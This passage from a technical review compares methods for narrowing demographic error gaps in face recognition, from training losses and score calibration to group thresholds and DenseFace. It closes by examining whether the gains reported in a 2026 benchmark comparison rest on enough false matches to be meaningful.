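Other methods keep the group information and use it to rearrange the embeddings. *SensitiveLoss* (2020), an early example, adds a module to a pre-trained network and trains it on triplets of images chosen based on demographic group.

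Conti, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Face Recognition Using the von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model*, start from the observation that women's photographs may be more scattered around each person's centre, or different women's centres may be closer together. They model each person's embeddings as a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. A concentration κ sets how tight the cluster is, with one value for all men and another for all women. The loss is:

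loss = −log { C(κ_y) exp(κ_y cos θ_y) ÷ Σ_k C(κ_k) exp(κ_k cos θ_k) }

As in ArcFace, θ_y is the angle to the person's own centre, and the sum runs over everyone in the training set. C(κ) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the two values of κ are equal, the loss is an ordinary softmax loss without a margin. The module has one hidden layer. Computing the embeddings took four hours, and training the module on a single graphics card then took eight. The module needs gender labels only during training.

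The team could not predict the best values of κ, so they searched for them on one dataset and tested three settings on another, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). The table shows the ratios between the worse-served and better-served gender. Both genders have the same threshold, set so that the gender with more false matches has an FMR of 0.0001.

| Embeddings | Overall FNMR | FNMR ratio | FMR ratio |
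|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.078% | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| PASS | 0.315% | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Module tuned for false matches | 0.151% | 11.2 | 2.1 |
| Module tuned for false non-matches | 0.100% | 5.9 | 33.7 |
| Module tuned for both | 0.164% | 9.2 | 2.4 |

PASS widened the gap between men and women in false matches. It narrowed the relative gap in false non-matches, but raised the rate for both groups. If women have the higher false non-match rate, the published figures imply a rise from about 0.06% to 0.28% for men and from 0.58% to 1.25% for women.

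The module can narrow whichever gap the engineer chooses, but this usually widens the other. Tuning it for false non-matches made the FMR ratio seven times as large. The compromise setting narrowed both gaps here but doubled the overall FNMR. When Conti and colleagues tried that setting on three other networks, it narrowed both gaps on only one. An engineer would have to retune κ for each network, on a labelled test set large enough to measure both gaps.

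Centroid Fairness avoids this search. Conti and Clémençon (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in Facial Recognition Systems*, compute a target for each training score by finding the equivalent score in a reference group, for which they chose Caucasians. For a non-mated score s in group a, the target is the score at which the reference group has the same FMR:

target = FMR_ref⁻¹(FMR_a(s))

In the earlier example, group B has an FMR of 0.0030 at a score of 0.38, and group A has the same FMR at 0.32. With A as the reference, the target for a non-mated group B score of 0.38 is 0.32. Mated scores get their targets in the same way, from the FNMR. Using separate targets avoids the drawback of subtracting 0.06 from every group B score, which also lowered the mated scores.

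These targets depend on whether a pair is mated, which is unknown in a deployed system. The method therefore trains a small module to move the embeddings so that the scores come close to their targets. To keep training fast, it compares images with each person's average embedding rather than with one another. It also gives more weight to non-mated pairs with unusually high scores.

The team trained the module in 40 minutes on BUPT-Globalface and tested it on RFW at an overall FMR of 0.00001. They used every possible pair within each racial group, which gives far more false matches than RFW's standard 6,000 pairs. Both ratios divide the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean.

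| Embeddings | Overall FNMR | FMR ratio | FNMR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 13.39% | 3.13 | 1.31 |
| PASS, removing race | 30.60% | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| Centroid Fairness | 13.44% | 2.29 | 1.21 |

Centroid Fairness narrowed both gaps with almost no loss of overall accuracy, and the results at two other thresholds were similar. PASS, which removes race information from the representations, more than doubled the FNMR and barely changed the FMR ratio. Losses on IJB-C were much smaller in the original PASS experiments, so this version may have been badly tuned.

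On a separate verification test that compares dark and light skin, Centroid Fairness cut the FMR ratio from 3.15 to 1.51 at an overall FMR of 0.0001. With only two groups, this ratio is the square root of the worst-to-best ratio, so the higher group's FMR went from about ten times the other's to 2.3 times. Overall FNMR rose from 26.7% to 28.7%. There was also some levelling down. Conti and Clémençon acknowledge that, on the training data, the module made false non-matches more common for Caucasians while making them rarer for Asians and Indians.

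### Refitting the last layers

Last-layer retraining freezes all of an attribute classifier except its final layer, then refits that layer on a balanced dataset, such as one with equal numbers of blond men, blond women, dark-haired men and dark-haired women. With 512 features, the final layer has only 513 parameters, so the dataset can be far smaller than the original one. The features still contain gender, but gender doesn't predict hair colour in the balanced data, so using it as a shortcut no longer improves the fit. The method can't help if the network never learned the features needed to recognise hair colour in the group with the highest error rate.

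Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, correct a classifier without access to any of its layers. Their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, needs only the classifier's outputs and a small labelled audit set:

- Fit a simple model, the auditor, that predicts from a description of each image how far the classifier's output is from the truth.
- If the auditor's predictions are related to the real errors, adjust the classifier's output for every image in the direction the auditor indicates.
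- Repeat until the auditor finds no pattern larger than a set tolerance.

The auditor searches all the images, then separately searches those the classifier labelled positive and those it labelled negative. The auditor needs no race labels because it can find a group with high error rates using any image features correlated with the errors.

The team tested the algorithm on a gender classifier trained on CelebA, using LFW+a, a version of LFW, and the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB). They compared it with retraining the classifier's last two layers on the same audit data, which had worked better than the other forms of retraining they tried. These are the error rates, in per cent:

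| Test set and group | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Last two layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, Black women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| LFW+a, other women | 23.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| LFW+a, Black men | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| LFW+a, other men | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| PPB, darker-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| PPB, lighter-skinned women | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPB, darker-skinned men | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
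| PPB, lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Both methods greatly reduced errors on women's faces, on PPB using an audit set of just 855 people. Retraining had the lower error rate for darker-skinned women, but the test included only about 88 of them, so the difference is five faces. Kim and colleagues found that Multiaccuracy Boost did better than retraining when the audit set was even smaller.

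On LFW+a, men's overall error rate rose from 0.7% to 3.2% with Multiaccuracy Boost, which offset part of the gain. Per 1,000 photographs, the classifier made about 25 fewer errors on women and 20 more on men. The paper proves a "do-no-harm" guarantee, but it allows an audited group's error rate to rise to three times its original value plus a small constant.

The paper also reports an overall error rate of 4.1% for Multiaccuracy Boost on LFW+a, but its group results imply an overall rate of 4.9%. Women make up 21% of the test set and have an error rate of 11.3%, while men make up 79% and have a rate of 3.2%. The overall error rate was 5.4% for the original classifier and 3.8% for the retrained one, so retraining was clearly better overall on this dataset.

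The auditor can also help diagnose the classifier's errors. In the first round on PPB, the images it rated most likely to be misclassified were all of women, and those it rated least likely were of men in suits, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate suits with men. After one correction, the images rated most likely to be misclassified were all of dark-skinned women. An engineer could use these ratings to decide which photographs to collect next, even if the dataset has no race labels.

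## Adjusting match scores and thresholds

The remedy that takes the least work changes only how the system turns a similarity score into a decision, leaving the network and its embeddings as they are. An engineer can use a different threshold for some people, or correct the score before comparing it with a threshold shared by everyone.

In the earlier two-group example, non-mated scores average 0.10 in group A and 0.16 in group B, and at a common threshold of 0.38 group B's false match rate (FMR) is thirteen times group A's. Raising the threshold to 0.44 for group B alone makes the two FMRs equal. The cost depends on the mated scores. Suppose these average 0.70 in both groups but spread more widely in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.12 instead of 0.10. At 0.38, group A has an FMR of 0.00023 and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.07%. These are group B's rates at three thresholds:

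| Threshold for group B | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.316 | 0.026 | 0.07% |
| 0.38 | 0.0030 | 0.4% |
| 0.44 | 0.00023 | 1.5% |

Setting group B's threshold to match group A's false match rate (FMR) raises group B's false non-match rate (FNMR) from about 6 times group A's to 22 times. Setting it to match group A's FNMR instead leaves group B's FMR at 110 times group A's. No threshold for group B matches both rates, because its mated and non-mated scores overlap more than group A's.

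Adjusting a group's threshold can correct a shift that moves its mated and non-mated scores equally, but fixing poorer separation between them requires better photographs, a better network, or a correction that varies between people within the group.

### A threshold for each group

In *Face Recognition* (2020), Robinson, Livitz and colleagues introduced the BFW dataset and found that the best threshold varied across its subgroups. Giving each subgroup its own threshold narrowed the gaps and improved overall performance. Robinson's thesis, *Automatic Face Understanding* (2021), reports that under a single threshold, some subgroups' false positive rates differed from the intended rate by up to 200%. Separate thresholds reduced these differences.

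To set a group's threshold, an engineer collects non-mated pairs from that group and finds the score that only the target share of those pairs reaches. With 10,000 independent pairs and a target FMR of 0.001, that is the tenth-highest score. Because only ten pairs reach that score, the FMR on new pairs could easily be anywhere from half to 1.7 times the target. Thresholds are least reliable for groups with few calibration images.

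The system also needs each person's group label for every comparison. If it wrongly treats 10% of group B's pairs as group A's, group B's FMR is 0.00051, more than twice group A's, so a modest labelling error undoes much of the correction. A member of group A misclassified as group B has an FNMR of 0.47% instead of 0.07%. Software that predicts the group can be far less accurate than this. Geradts tried a classifier trained on FairFace on another set of web photographs and abandoned it because it was right only 54% of the time.

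There is no obvious threshold for comparing two photographs with different group labels. Rejecting every such pair makes sense if the labels are correct, since the scheme puts each person in only one group, but labelling errors would cause true matches to be rejected. If software mislabels 5% of photographs at random in a two-group system, two photographs of the same person will get different labels 9.5% of the time. It is safer to record the group once, at enrolment, and use that label for every comparison with the stored photograph.

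Robinson's own work moved away from thresholds. *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021) describes thresholds as meant for cases where the subgroup is known, and instead proposes removing subgroup information from the embeddings.

### Normalising scores against a cohort

Score normalisation expresses a score relative to what strangers usually score:

s′ = (s − μ) ÷ σ

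Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores between a photograph and a cohort, a stored collection of other people's faces. Z-normalisation compares the enrolled photograph with the cohort, and T-normalisation compares the new photograph with it.

*Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues, 2024) restricts the cohort to people of the same gender or ethnic group as the person in the photograph. It also tests a simpler version that computes μ and σ once for each group, from pairs of people within the cohort. This version needs no extra comparisons during use and requires the person's group only at enrolment.

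In the two-group example, a normalised score of 3.5 corresponds to raw scores of 0.38 in group A and 0.44 in group B. The simpler version is therefore equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each group. It has the same FNMR of 1.5% in group B, and a wrong group label is equally harmful. It uses the cohort data more efficiently, because μ and σ depend on every score, not just the ten highest, but it assumes that the tail follows a normal curve.

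The team tested five networks on VGGFace2 at an overall FMR of 0.001. They combined the worst-to-geometric-mean ratios for both kinds of error into one figure, where 1 means parity. Z-normalisation with same-gender cohorts lowered this figure from 1.20–1.65 to 1.08–1.16. With same-ethnicity cohorts, it lowered the figure for four networks, in the best case from 4.01 to 1.36, but raised it for the fifth from 1.84 to 2.16. The overall true match rate (TMR) always changed by less than a point.

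But the combined figure does not show a trade-off. Linghu and colleagues found that normalising non-mated scores narrowed the gaps in FMR but widened those in FNMR, as in the example above. They tried to prevent this by modelling mated scores as well, but the results were less consistent. Other teams that re-tested score normalisation have reported less favourable results.

### Clusters in place of groups

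Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *Post-Comparison Mitigation of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition Using Fair Score Normalization*, avoid group labels by sorting the embeddings into 100 clusters of similar faces. For each cluster, they find the threshold that gives an FMR of 0.001 in comparisons involving at least one of its faces. If Δ is a cluster's threshold minus the overall threshold, the corrected score for two photographs is:

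s′ = s − ½ × (Δ₁ + Δ₂)

In the team's example, a mated pair scores 0.40 and fails at an overall threshold of 0.60. Both photographs belong to clusters with a threshold of 0.30, so each Δ is −0.30, the score rises to 0.70 and the pair passes. When the photographs fall in different clusters, the formula averages the two corrections, so comparisons across demographic groups need no special rule. The main risk is that the formula can overcorrect the scores of similar faces at the border between clusters with very different thresholds.

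Clusters are finer than demographic groups, so this method can change the order of scores within a group. It can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once, which a group threshold cannot do.

With the FaceNet network on Adience, a set of uncontrolled photographs, the false non-match rate (FNMR) fell from 51.3% to 26.0% for men and from 38.4% to 28.2% for women. On ColorFERET, a set of posed photographs, the FNMR fell from 31.8% to 25.5% for Asian people but rose from 10.9% to 12.8% for white people, so the gap narrowed partly because results for white people got worse. With a second network, the gender gap on Adience widened. These tests appear to hold the false match rate (FMR) at 0.001 within each demographic group. If so, they don't show how much the FMR differs between groups at a shared threshold.

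In *FairCal*, Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021) also use 100 clusters, but fit a curve in each that converts a score into the probability of a match. They want these probabilities to be calibrated for every group, meaning that 80% of the group's pairs with a probability of 80% are matches. For photographs in different clusters, FairCal averages the two probabilities, weighted by the number of calibration pairs in each cluster. If a cluster with 30,000 pairs gives 90% and one with 10,000 gives 60%, the result is 82.5%. The same curves work for any target FMR, whereas Terhörst's thresholds have to be recomputed for each.

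At a very loose overall FMR of 5%, FairCal reduced the ratio between Black and white people's FMRs from 15 to 1.2. It made almost no difference with a stronger network, ArcFace, at a stricter overall FMR of 0.1% on BFW. The subgroups' FMRs there differed from the overall rate by an average of 0.12 percentage points before calibration and 0.11 after.

Salvador's team also built a version that used people's true ethnic labels instead of clusters, but it performed no better on RFW. With one FaceNet model, TMR was 18.4% without calibration, 21.4% with the labels and 23.6% with the clusters. The clusters evidently capture differences that four ethnic categories miss.

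A classifier cannot have calibrated probabilities, equal FMRs and equal FNMRs all at once except under very strict conditions, such as when it makes no errors. Salvador and colleagues chose not to equalise FNMRs in FairCal because they consider false matches the greater danger in policing.

### Adaptive calibration

A face near the edge of a cluster can get a quite different correction from a near-identical face just across the border. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, replace the clusters with a correction that varies smoothly. For each pair, they compute the midpoint of the two embeddings, m = (z₁ + z₂) ÷ 2, which roughly indicates what kind of face is involved. The linear version then estimates the probability of a match by logistic regression:

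p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · m + c × s + b)))

Here s is the cosine similarity, and the method learns w, c and b from pairs labelled only as mated or non-mated. If c is positive, the system declares a match at a chosen probability p* when:

s ≥ [ln(p* ÷ (1 − p*)) − b − w · m] ÷ c

Every location in the embedding space thus has its own threshold. The method uses no group labels, either in training or in use, so mislabeled groups cannot affect it. A pair of images from two different groups gets the threshold for the midpoint between their embeddings.

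The density version starts from a probability based on the score alone, then adds a correction that depends on the score, the midpoint and the average distance from the midpoint to the 20 nearest midpoints in the calibration data. The correction can therefore differ between crowded and sparse regions. In a third version, a small neural network computes the probability.

Brown and Russell compared their method with earlier ones on RFW, using a 100-layer ArcFace network and a single overall FMR of 0.001. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group TMRs, and the last column gives the lowest area under the ROC curve for any group.

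| Method | Overall TMR | TMR gap, points | Worst group's area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 61.2% | 9.9 | 96.3% |
| Group thresholds | 63.2% | 21.1 | 96.3% |
| FairCal | 65.3% | 15.6 | 96.7% |
| Adaptive, linear | 62.4% | 8.1 | 97.0% |
| Adaptive, density | 63.4% | 18.0 | 97.4% |

Group thresholds doubled the gap in true match rate and left the area under the curve unchanged, since they can't change the order of scores within a group. This comparison puts group thresholds at a slight disadvantage, because Brown and Russell fitted them at a false match rate of 5% and tested them at 0.1%.

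Only the linear version narrowed the gap, and its 1.8-point improvement is smaller than the variation between test rounds. The density version had the best area under the curve, which covers all thresholds, but nearly doubled the gap at the strict threshold a border gate might use. With another network, MagFace, the density version raised the worst group's area under the curve from 94.1% to 95.9% but lowered the worst group's TMR from 44.5% to 39.0%. A buyer should check group error rates at the intended threshold before adopting it.

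The test is too small to measure false matches reliably. Each round has only 300 non-mated pairs per group, so an FMR of 0.001 implies about one false match across all four groups. On the much larger BFW test, with the same type of network, the linear and density versions changed the worst subgroup's TMR by less than a point.

### DenseFace and crowded regions

*DenseFace*, from September 2026, corrects each score for how crowded the embedding space is around the two faces. In a crowded region, many strangers look alike to the network, so the same similarity is weaker evidence of a match. The method works in four steps:

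- Build an anchor set of 54,000 people, with equal numbers from each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and average each person's embeddings.
- For each photograph, find the 128 anchors nearest to its embedding.
- Calculate how tightly those anchors are packed, which gives the local density κ.
- Compute a matching score from the two embeddings and their densities.

With r for the length of the 128 anchors' average and d for the 512 dimensions of an embedding, the density is:

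κ = r × (d − r²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Even neighbouring anchors are almost at right angles, so without an adjustment κ would be nearly the same for everybody. DenseFace therefore subtracts 60 degrees from the angle between each pair of anchors before computing r, and treats any angle below 60 degrees as zero.

The last step models each face as a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the bell curve on a sphere described in the previous section, centred on its embedding and with concentration κ. The score measures how likely it is that both distributions belong to the same person:

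S = log C(κ₁) + log C(κ₂) − log C(‖κ₁z₁ + κ₂z₂‖)

C is the same constant as before. Under these formulas, a small difference in crowding greatly changes the cosine similarity needed to reach a given score. For example, if the anchors around both faces are all 80 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.30 gives the same score as 0.42 where the anchors are 78 degrees apart.

The results below compare each group's FMR with that of Caucasians, using the same threshold for every group. At this threshold, the FMR for Caucasians is 0.001. RB-WebFace is a larger collection of web photographs. In each cell, the first figure is for cosine similarity and the second is for DenseFace.

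| Network and test set | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace (WebFace12M), RFW | 6.66 → 1.71 | 4.77 → 1.19 | 5.44 → 1.36 |
| CosFace (Glint360K), RFW | 8.82 → 0.91 | 7.69 → 0.43 | 5.96 → 0.62 |
| AdaFace (MS1MV2), RB-WebFace | 2.86 → 1.39 | 5.34 → 3.07 | 4.74 → 1.75 |

This is the best evidence in this section for any method that addresses false matches. The RFW figures use about 50 million non-mated pairs per group, so chance has little effect on them. But the correction can overshoot. With CosFace, it reduced the Asian FMR to less than half the Caucasian FMR.

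The outcome also depends heavily on the number of neighbours. With CosFace, the African FMR was 0.03 times the Caucasian one with 10 neighbours, 0.91 times with 128 and 4.89 times with 1,024. The researchers compared these settings on RFW itself, which probably makes the results there look better than they should, and the improvement on RB-WebFace with AdaFace was smaller. An engineer would have to tune the number of neighbours for each network on a large test set with group labels.

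A gap in false non-matches remains. When every group has an FMR of 0.001, the strongest network misses 0.68% of Asian mated pairs and 0.16% of Caucasian ones using DenseFace, compared with 0.59% and 0.18% using cosine similarity.

DenseFace does not need group labels when it is used, but software labels the race and gender of its anchors, and labelling errors can unbalance the anchor set. These errors matter because balancing the anchors produced most of the improvement. In an earlier form of the method with CosFace, balancing cut the African ratio from 8.02 to 0.82. Comparisons across groups need no special rule because each face has its own density. In a test that compared all 40,607 RFW images with one another, TMR at an FMR of one in a million rose from 94.7% to 95.3%.

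Searching the anchor set makes a batch of eight photographs take almost six times as long to process. A small network that predicts the density directly adds less than 2% to the processing time, and it narrowed the gaps slightly further.

### When calibration data go out of date

Every method here relies on scores or embeddings from one particular network, so engineers have to recompute the thresholds, cohort statistics, clusters, calibration curves or anchors when a vendor updates it. New cameras and a changed mix of users can also make them wrong, without any visible fault in the software.

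Probabilities also depend on how common matches are. Suppose half the pairs in a calibration set are mated, as in RFW, and a certain score gives a 90% probability of a match. That score is nine times as likely for a mated pair as for a non-mated one. If only one in 1,000 comparisons in actual use is mated, the probability of a match at that score is 0.9%. A fixed threshold would still have the same FMR, but an officer who read "90%" on the screen would greatly overestimate the chance of a match.

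Having little calibration data for one group causes subtler harm. When Brown and Russell removed 95% of the African pairs from their calibration data, the average squared error of the probabilities for African faces rose from 0.066 to 0.077 with the linear version. With a simple curve based on the score alone, it rose only from 0.0745 to 0.0753, so the more flexible linear version went from more accurate than the curve to less accurate. The neural network version is riskier still, with about 527,000 parameters to fit. On a dataset with 5,400 calibration pairs, it cut TMR from 88.7% to 47.0%.

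A method can also fail on new kinds of image. Geradts tested a form of T-normalisation that uses only the 100 highest cohort scores. It halved the differences between groups on simulated video, but on real surveillance images it gave 4% to 7% of non-mated pairs scores that supported a match.

### Should a system use race to decide?

Group thresholds can give two people with the same score different outcomes because of their race. Terhörst and colleagues cite the right to non-discrimination in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights as a reason to fix biased systems, but a rule that treats people differently by race could be challenged on the same ground. Salvador and colleagues consider the version of their method that uses ethnic labels impractical, partly because discrimination or privacy rules might forbid it. If software infers race, the system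 has to classify everyone it photographs, and no threshold is correct for people of mixed ancestry. The correction can also burden the people it is meant to protect. In the example, it makes the system reject legitimate users in group B nearly four times as often.

Supporters of group thresholds can reply that a common threshold already treats people differently, because the same score can be stronger evidence of a match in one group than in another. In the example, a score of 0.40 is ten times as likely for a mated pair as for a non-mated one in group A, but only 2.6 times as likely in group B. Ignoring the group therefore exaggerates the evidence against members of group B. Geradts found this effect in forensic comparisons of surveillance images, where a single conversion from scores to strength of evidence overstated the evidence against the most affected groups by a factor of about two.

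Even so, Geradts rejects a separate conversion for each group. An examiner would have to know and verify the suspect's group, and a demographic label would enter the calculation of evidence. In his tests, separate conversions also did not improve the overall quality of the evidence. He prefers normalisation without labels, although it only narrows the gap.

Methods that don't use demographic labels only partly answer the objection. Embeddings contain information about race, and in DenseFace the anchors nearest to a face come disproportionately from its own racial group, so the correction still affects some groups more than others. But the correction depends on how many similar faces surround a person, which is directly relevant to how far a match can be trusted. A white man in a crowded region is treated the same way. This is easier to justify than a threshold set by race, particularly when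 software has to guess the race.

A stricter threshold for everybody avoids treating the two groups differently, but it causes more false non-matches in both. British police have faced the same trade-off in setting the threshold for their searches.

Engineers who correct match scores without using race labels still need a labelled test set to check whether the correction worked. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, which include remote biometric identification, to examine their data for possible bias.

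## Checking whether a reported gain is real

An error gap can shrink on paper because of a larger network, a lucky training run or a lenient measure, even if the new method does nothing. Six checks, in this order, rule out most of these explanations:

- Same network and data: train the method and its baseline on the same images with the same network.
- One threshold: compare the groups at a single threshold, as a deployed system would.
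- Each group's error rates before and after: see whether the worse-served group gained or the others lost.
- Repeated runs: train both versions several times from different random starting points, and see whether the difference between them exceeds the variation between runs.
- A second test set: repeat the comparison on different people and photographs.
- General benchmarks: confirm that the system still recognises people well on standard tests.

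In August 2026, Linghu and colleagues re-ran a range of earlier methods alongside their own, DeSCon. Their comparison covers four of the six checks. They report neither error rates for individual groups nor repeated runs.

### Nine methods under one setup

The team trained a 50-layer and a 100-layer version of each network from scratch on BUPT-Balancedface, for 30 passes through the data. The table shows the results on Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), with the 50-layer figure first in each cell and the 100-layer figure second. The true match rate (TMR) and the Gini coefficients use one threshold for everyone, while the two accuracy columns use a separate threshold for each group.

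| Method | TMR, % | Gini of FMR | Gini of FNMR | Mean accuracy, % | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (baseline) | 74.1 / 75.4 | 0.637 / 0.879 | 0.135 / 0.157 | 95.43 / 95.99 | 0.93 / 0.67 |
| Terhörst's clusters | 74.2 / 75.7 | 0.637 / 0.879 | 0.138 / 0.156 | 95.41 / 95.97 | 0.93 / 0.71 |
| Score normalisation | 75.3 / 76.1 | 0.576 / 0.697 | 0.108 / 0.139 | 95.43 / 95.99 | 0.93 / 0.67 |
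| DeFT | 72.2 / 76.6 | 0.758 / 0.940 | 0.113 / 0.150 | 95.18 / 95.89 | 1.04 / 0.74 |
| RamFace | 73.1 / 78.0 | 0.819 / 0.940 | 0.115 / 0.160 | 95.43 / 96.14 | 1.05 / 0.74 |
| MixFairFace | 77.2 / 75.6 | 0.758 / 0.577 | 0.086 / 0.116 | 95.53 / 96.02 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Labelless | 73.2 / 77.8 | 0.758 / 0.637 | 0.133 / 0.160 | 95.08 / 95.78 | 1.01 / 0.78 |
| DeSCon-All | 76.1 / 77.4 | 0.697 / 0.758 | 0.115 / 0.126 | 95.33 / 96.04 | 0.89 / 0.75 |
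| DeSCon-WG | 76.9 / 77.0 | 0.819 / 0.819 | 0.116 / 0.136 | 95.43 / 96.16 | 0.93 / 0.67 |
| DeSCon-Hard | 74.7 / 75.8 | 0.577 / 0.637 | 0.119 / 0.133 | 95.49 / 96.01 | 0.99 / 0.92 |

Labelless (2024) adapts the margins of the training loss without group labels. DeSCon-All pushes each image away from images of other people in every group. DeSCon-WG uses only images of other people in the same group, and DeSCon-Hard uses only the ten most similar of those.

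Methods tested in an identical setup may still not be treated equally. The team wrote its own implementations of RamFace and Labelless, so weak results for these two may come from the implementations rather than the methods. It ran DeFT and Terhörst's clusters with default settings. It also developed two of the methods being compared, DeSCon and score normalisation.

The ranking of methods also depends on the setup. RamFace's TMR was one percentage point below ArcFace's with a 50-layer network and almost three points above it with a 100-layer network. Terhörst's clusters had very little effect here, but when Linghu and colleagues tried them on RFW in 2024 with a weaker 34-layer network, TMR fell from 24.2% to 2.2%.

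### Why score normalisation left accuracy unchanged

Score normalisation has exactly the same mean accuracy and standard deviation as ArcFace at both depths, yet with 50 layers the Gini coefficient of FMR fell from 0.637 to 0.576. Accuracy did not change because it is measured with a separate threshold for each group. Normalising by group applies one increasing function to all of a group's scores, so the scores stay in the same order. The threshold that best separates the group's mated and non-mated pairs shifts with the scores and makes the same errors as before.

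In the earlier two-group example, the best thresholds of 0.37 and 0.43 both become about 3.4, and accuracy stays the same. Results do change for a system that uses one threshold for everyone, because that threshold now gives both groups the same FMR.

### Eleven false matches

The drop from 0.637 to 0.576 probably amounts to a single false match, because the RFW coefficients seem to be based on only 11 false matches in total. Readers can work out that total from the coefficients.

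For four groups with equal numbers of non-mated pairs, let n₁ to n₄ be the numbers of false matches, sorted from lowest to highest, and T their total. The Gini coefficient then simplifies to:

G = [3(n₄ − n₁) + (n₃ − n₂)] ÷ (3T)

If T is 11, the numerator of this fraction is always odd, so the coefficient can only take values such as 19/33, 21/33 or 23/33, which are 0.061 apart. The 2026 paper reports 34 different RFW results, including those from its side experiments, and every one is within 0.001 of such a value. The differences could come from the team's cleaning of RFW, which may have left the groups slightly unequal.

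The paper doesn't give the number of false matches, so the figure of 11 is inferred from its coefficients. The size of the test supports that figure. RFW has about 3,000 non-mated pairs in each group, or 12,000 in all. In 2024 the team set its threshold at an overall FMR of 0.001, which would allow about 12 false matches. If it did the same in 2026, and cleaning left slightly fewer than 12,000 pairs, the limit would allow at most 11 false matches.

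These counts reproduce the two coefficients:

| False matches in the four groups | Calculation | Gini of FMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 7 | (3 × 7 + 0) ÷ 33 | 0.636 |
| 0, 2, 3, 6 | (3 × 6 + 1) ÷ 33 | 0.576 |

One false match has moved from the worst group to another. Moving two more, to give 0, 0, 3 and 8, raises the coefficient to 0.818. So the whole range among the 50-layer results, from the best method to the worst, could come from two false matches. (Other counts also fit these coefficients, so nobody can work out from them which groups had the errors.)

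Chance alone would produce larger differences than this. If the true group rates were in the proportions 0, 2, 2 and 7, the coefficient would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 across random sets of 11 false matches.

The false non-match results are based on far more errors, nearly 800 per group for ArcFace with 50 layers. If the pairs are independent, the Gini coefficient of FNMR has a standard error of roughly 0.01. The choice of pairs is therefore unlikely to explain MixFairFace's drop from 0.135 to 0.086, but it could more easily explain DeSCon-Hard's drop to 0.119.

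A better test of false matches compares every photograph with every other, as *MixFairFace* does. RFW's 40,000 or so images form about 800 million pairs, which gives around 8,000 false matches at an FMR of 0.00001. Many of these involve the same photographs, so they carry less information than 8,000 independent errors would, but far more than 11 errors would.

### Each group's rates, and repeated runs

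Linghu and colleagues left out the group error rates because the Gini coefficients already summarise them. But a coefficient can't show who gained and who lost. *MixFairFace* does give group rates, and they show what a summary can hide. These are its results on RFW after training on BUPT-Balancedface, with plain CosFace first and MixFairFace second:

| Group | TMR | False matches per 100,000 pairs |
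|---|---|---|
| African | 87.2% → 86.5% | 2.61 → 2.16 |
| Asian | 81.8% → 83.9% | 0.41 → 0.79 |
| Caucasian | 84.1% → 83.9% | 0.20 → 0.29 |
| Indian | 87.0% → 86.4% | 0.84 → 0.69 |

Asians, who had the lowest TMR, gained two points, and the other groups lost less than one, which is a real improvement in false non-matches. The false match results are more mixed. The false match rate for Asian faces nearly doubled. The ratio between the African and Caucasian rates fell from 13 to about 7, partly because African faces had fewer false matches and partly because Caucasian faces had more.

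Missing repeat runs are harder to make up for. Linghu and colleagues (2024) drew five random sets of pairs from RFW and measured how much the results varied. The standard deviation of TMR ranged from 0.04 to 2.7 points, depending on the network. Most of the TMR differences from ArcFace in the 2026 table are smaller than 2.7 points, and retraining the networks would add more variation.

Results for attribute classifiers also vary between training runs. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) reports a mean and a spread for each method on CelebA's blond-hair task. The gap in accuracy between men and women with the same hair colour was 14.2 ± 0.8 points with ordinary training, 9.1 ± 3.2 with one remedy and 6.7 ± 2.4 with another. Both remedies narrowed the gap, but a comparison based on a single run of each could easily have ranked them in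 the wrong order.

### A second test set

The 2026 comparison also covers the eight groups in Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW). The first figure in each cell is again for 50 layers.

| Method | TMR, % | Gini of FMR | Gini of FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 76.6 / 78.0 | 0.440 / 0.641 | 0.198 / 0.216 |
| RamFace | 77.9 / 78.5 | 0.662 / 0.577 | 0.190 / 0.208 |
| MixFairFace | 78.5 / 78.4 | 0.545 / 0.503 | 0.156 / 0.188 |
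| DeSCon-All | 77.3 / 79.0 | 0.546 / 0.377 | 0.177 / 0.191 |
| DeSCon-WG | 77.6 / 79.2 | 0.545 / 0.546 | 0.179 / 0.199 |
| DeSCon-Hard | 77.4 / 79.9 | 0.418 / 0.344 | 0.178 / 0.194 |

MixFairFace again spreads false non-matches most evenly, but even this result, its strongest, depends on the faces used. On a third test set, VGGFace2, it did worse than ArcFace with 50 layers (0.149 against 0.133) and better with 100 (0.132 against 0.144).

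The BFW coefficients of false match rate are based on only about 27 false matches. DeSCon-Hard's improvement with 50 layers, from 0.440 to 0.418, could therefore come from a single false match falling in a different group. The improvement with 100 layers, from 0.641 to 0.344, is more persuasive because at least four of the 27 would have to change groups to produce it.

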